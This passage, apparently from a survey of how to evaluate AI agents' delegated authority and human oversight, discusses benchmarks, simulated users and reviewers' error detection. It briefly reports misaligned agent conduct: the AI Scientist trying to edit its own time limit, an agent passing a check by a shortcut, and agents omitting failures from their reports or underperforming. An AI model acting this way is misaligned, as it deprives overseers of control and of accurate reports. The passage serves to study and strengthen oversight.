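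*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from a Max Planck Institute in Germany, takes a more favourable view and credits benchmarks with driving progress despite long-standing complaints about gaming and narrow goals. Developers train their models however they like, test them on the same held-out data and compare the rankings. This is a good defence of benchmarks where people agree on what counts as better, but it is less helpful for autonomy, where a higher score is not necessarily better and two reasonable definitions give opposite rankings.

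### Slow agreement, ageing instruments and borrowed tests

Social scientists have studied concepts such as democracy for decades without agreeing on one definition, while AI developers release new models every few months. A critic could reasonably fear that evaluators will still be debating how to define autonomy when the agents they meant to test are obsolete.

Wallach and colleagues ask each team to state its own definition, which it can do before everyone agrees on one. Adcock and Collier separate disputes about concepts from problems of measurement, so two teams that disagree about what autonomy is can still check whether each other's instruments work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a sequence of steps: state the conclusion you want to draw, list what would have to be true for the score to support it, look for evidence for and against each condition, and limit the conclusion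 to what that evidence supports. A company that only wants to predict a clerk's workload could apply these steps straight away to the share of work an agent completes without approval.

AI may also speed up defining concepts. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) mentions AI-assisted systems that find borderline cases for a researcher to rule on. One such case might be a manager's standing permission to buy from a certain supplier, which could count as approval for every later order or for none. Slow agreement is still a bigger problem for legislators, who need one definition for everyone, than for a single company.

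Instruments can also become invalid when models change. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may instead measure another model's policy on refusing requests. The approval-free share could become invalid in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose an update lets the supplier-choosing agent make its nine look-ups in three tool calls instead of nine. Its 100 purchases now take 400 calls, and 40 still need approval, so its score falls from 96% to 90% even though the manager approves as many orders as before.

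The usual reply is to keep the definition and retest the instrument. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking any reusable instrument on different model versions. Makers of wearable health devices face a similar problem, and *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) treats validity as something to re-evaluate throughout a device's life, for instance after a firmware update. Feng and colleagues would make retesting a condition of certification. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

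Repeated checking costs money, but a careful definition can reduce the need for it. If the company had counted purchases instead of tool calls, the update would not have affected the score.

A more serious objection is that social scientists' measures have validity problems, and applying the measures to AI can make these problems worse. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. On questionnaires where agreeing always indicated more of a trait, the models' answers looked consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 (1 is perfect consistency). When questionnaires balanced these statements with oppositely worded ones, consistency fell to around zero or below. The models probably tended to agree with whatever statement they saw.

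*GYROval* also reports that a survey index of people's values does not measure the same thing in every country. Welzel, who created the index, denies that it has to meet a strict standard of equivalence, so social scientists disagree about the test of validity as well as the result.

Changing the instrument can also change what a model appears to prefer. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares five models' preferences about 15 outcomes using several instruments. Measurement specialists conventionally ask for a reliability of at least 0.80 before using a score to decide an individual case. Only the preference about keeping or losing human oversight reached that level, at 0.894, and 11 of the 15 outcomes scored below 0.50. Even a consistently measured preference for oversight is weak evidence about how an agent behaves under supervision.

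Statistical methods borrowed from psychology can also mislead. Psychologists use factor models to estimate the abilities behind people's test scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that when researchers apply these methods to language models, the main "ability" they extract is often little more than the language model's size. Kearns built a model that accounts for size, and it fitted the benchmark results better than the standard factor model. It also predicted results on new benchmarks better than a rival method from computer science.

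Wallach and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people, and want evaluators to borrow the process of defining and checking a concept instead. The failures above partly support this view, because researchers found them by comparing instruments and asking what else a score might reflect. But evaluators can follow this process and still end up with a bad measure.

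It also provides no rule for when a measure is valid enough. Wallach and colleagues think there is no definitive answer, but they think higher stakes call for stronger evidence. The company could use a rough estimate of the approval-free share to plan the clerk's hours, since a mistake would mean paying some overtime. It should have much better evidence before letting the agent that chooses suppliers place all 100 orders without approval.

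## Measuring what is delegated and whether the agent stays within it

A company that lets an agent place orders without approval needs to know whether each order was right and whether the agent had the authority to place it. Benchmarks rarely cover authority. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 27 include it. The papers for only 15 of those 27 describe a grader that checks how the agent handled authority.

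### From request to report

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The model turns the goal into a plan and carries out the plan with tools, and it can go wrong at either step.

A computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on routine research tasks found that one agent had reached an acceptable answer by the wrong method. The task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

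A tester can find where a task went wrong by following it from the request to the final report. They can start by listing the decisions the task involves and counting how many the request settles. For example, "Order filters for the workshop" leaves open the type, quantity, supplier and delivery date. But a request rarely defines the agent's full authority, which also depends on company policy, spending limits and the product's default settings.

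Adding detail to the request also changes what the test measures. The laboratory's researchers debated two versions of a prompt. The short one gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while the long one added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project supervisor worried that the long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would get credit for the researchers' planning.

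The agent then has to interpret the request. If a tester leaves out a detail to see whether the agent asks for it, counting the agent's questions is not enough, because an agent that asks about everything would score well without saving anyone time.

If the agent writes a plan, the tester can compare it with the rules, for example by checking that it includes the manager's approval for an order above $5,000. However, agents often change their plans when they run into problems. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, an agent built to automate research, had a time limit for its experiments. When some ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A review of the original plan would probably have missed this.

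During execution, software can easily detect a call to a forbidden tool by comparing each call with the agent's permissions, but a permitted call can still be a mistake. In another laboratory task, the error to look for was a shift of one video frame in every label. This can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

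The tester can check the agent's report against the company's records. If the agent reports placing 12 orders and the ordering system shows 11, the report is wrong. Checking whether the report leaves out something the user needed to know is harder, because someone has to read the trace. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, whose five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking an agent to explain its steps is quicker, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

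### Right results and authorised actions

The purchasing agent can get an order right without authority, or get it wrong while following every rule. It can also fail and not mention it. A check of the final orders does not distinguish all of these cases:

| Outcome | Example | What a check of the orders shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right result within its authority | It orders the $3,000 pump that the workshop wanted | A correct order |
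| Right result outside its authority | It orders the correct $8,000 pump without asking the manager | A correct order |
| Wrong result within its authority | It orders ten boxes of filters for $400 when the workshop wanted one | A wrong order |
| Failure left out of the report | A supplier rejects an order, and the agent reports that it placed every order | A missing order, but not the false report |

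Suppose 980 of the agent's 1,000 monthly orders are correct, but the agent placed 30 of those without a required approval. Its score for correct orders is 98%, but only 95% of its orders are both correct and authorised. The 30 orders did no harm this time, but the manager had no chance to stop them, and the next unapproved order might be wrong.

The company would also respond differently to each problem. It could block orders above $5,000 in the ordering software, which would stop the agent from buying the $8,000 pump on its own but would not prevent the order for ten boxes of filters. If the agent reports that a supplier has rejected an order, a clerk can order from another supplier the same day. Otherwise, the workshop may not find out until the part fails to arrive.

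An agent can place a wrong or unauthorised order and also fail to report the failure, so for each task a tester should record separately whether the result was correct, whether the agent had the authority to act, and whether it reported any failure.

### Tests with a written policy and a simulated user

Many current tests of authority follow the design of *τ-bench* (2024), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. According to *CAST* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the shop's database contains 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools for the shop, seven of which can change records.

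The designers wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one outcome. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches this outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

The tools enforce part of the policy. For example, they return an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. It must use a passenger's membership status and cabin class to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts any number the agent enters. A test of whether an agent stays within its authority needs some rules that the tools don't enforce, because the agent can't break the ones they do.

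An agent can exceed its authority and still get full marks if the final result is correct. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would look the same as if the customer had confirmed. A database check also can't separate an agent that correctly refuses a request from one that does nothing, since both leave the same records. *Veritas* (2026) found tasks in the successor τ²-bench on which the checker did not distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

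A newer version, *DuplexWorld* (2026), applies the method to spoken conversations. In another, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the agent under test has to build a customer-service agent for a client. In some of the 53 tasks, it can learn part of the requirements only by interviewing the simulated client. This is closer to ordinary delegation, in which the person making a request seldom writes down everything that matters.

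Tasks with exactly one permitted outcome are difficult to write. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, corrected 101 of its 580 tasks after a manual review. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the original benchmark, also repairs invalid tasks in it. If the answer key is wrong, a test may penalise an agent for following the policy.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

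These tests also depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. Each person then played the customer in four tasks.

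The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. Its average with simulated customers was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The averages are close because larger differences at individual difficulty levels partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

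Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap at the 60% level. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so if luck had affected which tasks fell at the 60% level, their success rate should have risen on a second try.

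Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulation and reality was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and a company that tested only with simulated customers would not learn this. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

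The same agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks also varied with the model playing the customer, from 67.0% to 75.9% across four models.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had made the mistake. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. Simulations could therefore miss misunderstandings that agents will meet in use. However, the participants were playing a role and could forget part of their instructions, whereas a real customer knows what they want to return. The study may therefore exaggerate how often customers cause failures.

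*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers had 451 people carry out all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. These models were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. A simulated workshop employee might give the purchasing agent the filter's type, quantity and delivery date in one message, whereas a real employee would write "need more filters".

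Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Satisfaction and compliance need separate measures because a customer may be delighted with a refund that the agent had no authority to give. The participants' ratings therefore do not show that τ-bench was wrong.

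Better instructions for the simulator may help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulated customer to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a more realistic persona for one model, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for human resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulator can follow its instructions faithfully and still underrepresent dialects, accessibility needs or hostile users. It seems sensible to follow Zhou and colleagues' advice to use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks and report whether the ranking changes.

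### How much authority people give agents in practice

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of simulation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. It uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how independently an agent operates. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

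Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

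Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step, but acknowledges that they may also give the agent harder tasks.

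The agent also limited itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to seek approval. The data do not show whether it asked at the right moments.

80% of the tool calls from customers' agents appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

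The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real work. More importantly, the figures measure how much freedom people gave their agents but not whether the agents stayed within it. To find that out, a company would have to record both what the user had authorised and what the agent did.

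### What a delegation should specify

Tomašev and colleagues propose creating such a record before the work starts. Their paper describes a design for delegation between people and agents, or between agents, and reports no experiment. The delegator would specify in writing the agent's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report and how someone will verify the result. Permissions for routine work could be permanent, but in high-stakes settings they would last only as long as the task.

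They also propose "contract-first decomposition". If nobody can verify a task's result, the delegator splits the task until each part has a suitable check. "Find a good supplier" is hard to verify, but a company could ask the agent to get three quotations and choose the cheapest one that meets the delivery date. The drawback is that the agent no longer uses much judgement. If the cheapest supplier has a poor reputation, the agent will pass every check and still make a bad choice.

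Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls a delegation legitimate if it is compatible with the user's continued ability to supervise, revise and judge. It proposes five conditions for this and lists possible indicators for each. The last column below adds a test the company could run on its purchasing agent.

| Condition | Mateescu's indicators | Possible test |
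|---|---|---|
| Authorisation: users decide what to delegate and can change it | Detailed permissions, explicit settings, ways to revoke authority | Withdraw permission to use a supplier and see whether orders stop |
| Bounded scope: the authority has clear limits | Spending limits, restricted areas, rules for referring decisions | Request an $8,000 purchase that the agent could split |
| Intelligible oversight: users can reconstruct what happened and why | Logs, explanations, audit trails, summaries | Ask a clerk to find out from the log why the agent chose a supplier |
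| Contestability: users can interrupt, revise or reverse actions | Overrides, rollback, appeals, human review | Try to cancel a sample of orders and count how many still arrive |
| Preserved human capacities: users keep the ability to supervise and judge | Periodic reviews, active confirmations | Have staff place some orders themselves and check their work |

Most of the indicators show that a mechanism exists, not that it works. A company could have a complete log that no clerk can understand and a cancellation button that suppliers ignore. Mateescu says he does not want to reduce legitimacy to a simple metric, and he sets no thresholds, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same agent.

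The evidence for the fifth condition is also indirect. He cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, but notes that it did not study delegation to agents. People who think less critically may also be more inclined to use the tools.

### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent can stay within its permissions and still mislead the user about how well it did the work. If it does worse on some tasks than it could, the user might not notice, because a poor result can look like the agent's best.

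A tester can look for this by giving the agent matched tasks. For example, the tester could ask the purchasing agent to find replacements for two suppliers, giving a different reason for each change but keeping the searches equally difficult, and then compare the results.

Agents sometimes fail to report ordinary problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, substantially reduced these omissions, so a test of reporting has to include the agent's scaffold.

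Testers can measure omissions by creating an obstacle themselves. For example, they might remove a supplier's price list before 100 orders that require it, then count how many of the agent's reports mention that it was missing. This method covers only obstacles the testers thought of, but they don't have to read long traces to find out what each report should have included.

### Tasks shared among several agents

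The purchasing agent might pass part of its work to other agents, one to search for suppliers and another to place orders. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent should pass on only the permissions the next agent needs for its part of the task. The search agent could then read catalogues but not spend money.

The original limits also have to reach the last agent. Suppose the workshop says not to buy from a certain supplier, and each agent passes this on correctly 95% of the time. After four handovers, the instruction is still correct in about 81% of cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread through a long chain if every agent simply complies with the request it receives. A tester can put an unusual restriction in the first request and check whether the final order complies with it.

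Monitoring also becomes less direct. In their design, if agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that B checked carefully, so A has to trust B's checking. They suggest that an independent body could certify B's checking.

Adding agents to check one another may not make the work safer, because each might rely on another to do the checking. Passi and Singh note that a group of agents can also fail through poor communication, for example when one does not request information it needs or passes on only part of the information it has. A tester could insert the same known errors into the work of a single agent and of a team, then compare how many go undetected.

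Agents that serve different people can cause a related problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. For example, if two workshops each had a purchasing agent and filters were scarce, both agents might order more than their workshop needed. Each order could be correct and authorised, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the shortage.

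### Questions without an agreed answer

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) reports that no common test format records who acts for whom, what was delegated and what was promised to other parties. Even with such a format, testers would have to settle three questions.

One delegated action could be a tool call, an order or everything the agent does in response to a request. Anthropic counted tool calls because it could not reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and the irreversible calls occur independently, a task with 50 calls has about a 33% chance of including at least one. The chance is lower if they cluster in a few tasks. A tester who counts orders instead of purchases can miss a violation when the purchasing agent splits an $8,000 purchase into several orders.

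Discretion is hard to score because people delegate it when several outcomes may be acceptable. One supplier might be cheaper, another faster and a third more reliable. τ-bench avoids this problem by allowing only one outcome. If a tester accepted any choice that followed the rules, a careless choice would score as well as a thoughtful one. If the purchasing manager graded the choices, agents that shared the manager's preferences would score higher. A panel of experts might disagree, which would be informative but would not produce a score.

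Testers must decide how to divide the credit or blame for an outcome among the user, the agent and any other agents. Suppose an employee asks for "filters" without giving the type, the purchasing agent guesses instead of asking, and a second agent approves the order. If any of the three had acted differently, the wrong filters would not have arrived. Counting the mistake against all three would turn 20 wrong orders into 60 errors. Giving each a third of the blame would assign too much to the second agent if it never saw the employee's request.

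*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formal method for dividing responsibility for errors among the agents in a chain. Even apart from legal liability, the company has to decide what each party should have known and done so that it can improve the system. It could test this by changing one part at a time, such as by giving the second agent the original request and counting how many more wrong orders it stops.

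## Measuring whether a person can catch an agent's errors

The company could also count how many wrong orders a person stops. Suppose a clerk now reviews all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's monthly orders before they go to suppliers, and 20 of them are wrong.

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Organisations can easily record that a reviewer exists, count the approvals or ask how confident the reviewer feels, but none of this shows how many errors the reviewer misses.

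### Reviewers, approvals and confidence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, partly because users have to check an agent's steps while trying to do their own work.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. This is harder to check than whether a reviewer exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and costly experiments in many settings.

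The approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and suggests that they may do so out of habit. That is plausible, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if the agent rarely asked to do anything dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the purchasing agent's orders, only two percentage points fewer than someone who approved them all without reading them.

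A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax, testers in an Anthropic experiment caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier-based mode the default, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat it. A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier each stopped.

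Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were usually confident about the faulty code they had accepted.

### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a suitcase. In the clerk's case, the theory starts from the hit rate H, the share of wrong orders that the clerk stops, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct orders that the clerk stops.

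The theory combines these rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that every order looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong orders look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer stops any order above a cut-off level of suspicion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to stop orders and negative when the reviewer stops them readily.

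Two hypothetical reviewers of the purchasing agent's orders might compare as follows:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong orders stopped, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Correct orders stopped, out of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Bias c | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Reviewer B catches more errors, but reviewer A is better at telling wrong orders from correct ones. If A became suspicious enough to catch 16 errors too, the theory predicts that A would stop about 142 correct orders, compared with B's 196.

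The company might still prefer B. As they work now, B catches four more errors than A but also stops 147 more correct orders. That is worthwhile if a missed error costs the company more than about 37 times as much as stopping a correct order.

Counting right decisions would be misleading here. A clerk who approved every order would catch no errors but would still be right 980 times, compared with 943 for Reviewer A and 800 for Reviewer B.

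The hit rate can also mislead if nobody reports the false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some containing a planted error. The models together caught at least 99% of the errors, but one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% when the recommendation came with a more detailed account of how the assistant had checked it. A reviewer with a 96% false-alarm rate would stop about 941 of the 980 correct purchase orders. The models were always shown the evidence against each wrong recommendation, so people who have to find it in a long log would probably catch fewer errors.

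### Why researchers plant errors

One month of orders would not be enough to estimate a clerk's hit rate precisely. If the clerk caught 12 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 39% to 78%, so the clerk might miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because there are 980 correct orders. If the clerk wrongly stopped 49 of them, the interval would be about 4% to 7%. Catching 60 of 100 errors would narrow the interval for the hit rate to about 50% to 69%, but it would take five months to collect that many errors.

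The company also wouldn't know that there had been 20 errors. It would know only about the 12 the clerk stopped, and the other eight would be among 939 approved orders. Carefully rechecking 100 of those would find less than one error on average.

Researchers who study real work have the same difficulty. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent. These percentages are not hit rates in the sense used above, because another agent may have caught an error before the person could. The researchers found corrections in the record of the team's interactions, so they could easily have missed errors that nobody corrected.

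Researchers can avoid both problems by placing known errors, called seeded errors, in an agent's work. The company could add 80 wrong orders to a month's work and count how many the clerk stops. It would have to intercept any the clerk missed before they reached a supplier.

*EduPanel* (2026) used this method with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A hit rate therefore depends on which errors the testers plant. The clerk would probably do well if the company planted only orders for 1,000 boxes of filters, but that would not show how often the clerk notices an order for two boxes instead of one.

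### How planted errors affect the reviewer

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can change how people review. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications about visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. They compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (c rose), but their ability to recognise one (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller than the reported average.

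This could make a seeded test misleading. Reviewer A catches 60% of errors when 2% of orders are wrong. If the company tests A on a batch in which half the orders are wrong, A's bias might fall from 0.70 to 0. With the same d′ of 1.90, A would then catch 83% of the errors and stop 17% of the correct orders. The company would expect A to catch about 17 of the 20 errors in an ordinary month, but A would catch 12.

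Some organisations plant targets partly to keep people alert. Airport security systems project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students who searched for rare letters on a screen. They added searches with planted letters and told the students afterwards where the letter had been. In one experiment, this raised detection of unplanted letters from 68.0% to 75.6%.

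In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, but some of them saw only one of these letters in the planted searches. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the purchasing company planted only wrong quantities, the clerk might get better at noticing those but still miss orders sent to the wrong supplier.

The evidence about side effects is mixed. False alarms stayed rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier method, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, that increased both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. Reading a purchase order is quite different from finding a letter on a screen, so the effects on the clerk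 could be larger or smaller.

The company could limit the distortion by planting few errors and basing them on the agent's past mistakes. Planting 20 a month would raise the share of wrong orders only from 2% to about 4%, but planting 100 would take five months. The clerk might become less alert if the company stopped planting errors after the test, and the measured hit rate would then be too high. Continuing to plant them would make them part of normal oversight, so the measured rate would better reflect the clerk's usual performance.

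### Silent defects in a coding experiment

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some chose to check less when little was at stake, but others did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One of these found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then ran an experiment to see whether people would catch errors that came with no such warning.

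The 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. They had to make sure the agent's code passed automatic checks before submitting it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version of the code was correct. Each participant did two tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a blatant defect that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem.

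Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the work, based on their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

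Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Confidence was almost as high for failures as for successes, averaging 4.12 and 4.30 respectively in the first round of tasks.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than people who gave low ones. A manager might therefore learn something from a drop in one clerk's ratings, but could not use the ratings to compare two clerks.

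Visible activity was also a poor sign of effective oversight. Participants nearly always did some extra checking, but often it could not have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
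| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 fixed. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced this kind of evidence but did not realise what it meant.

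Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code, so the difference does not show how much longer they spent checking. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measurements of heart activity and breathing reliably indicated success.

The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, which may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

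This result is fragile because the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 came from only six. Even if every task were independent, the 95% intervals would overlap, at about 31% to 69% and 2% to 38%. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one and 40% of those that came after it. The published counts also differ slightly. The 40% figure implies 14 fixes in 35 tasks, but the two groups' fixes, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belonged to the smaller group, its result would be 2 in 11.

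The results also depended on the task. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times. The difference between the two groups remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task, but they call the evidence suggestive. Because the results depend on the task and on who takes part, 39% is not a general estimate of how many errors programmers catch. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

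Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they did not check more often. One said the results had made them think there "might be a trap" in the questions. Participants may have learned to check better, or may simply have come to expect planted defects.

False-alarm rates could help separate these explanations, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected or damaged correct code. The study therefore gives a hit rate but not d′ or c. If participants also rejected more correct code in the second round, greater suspicion would explain at least part of the improvement.

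### Three studies of a web agent

A clearer display of the agent's work might help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

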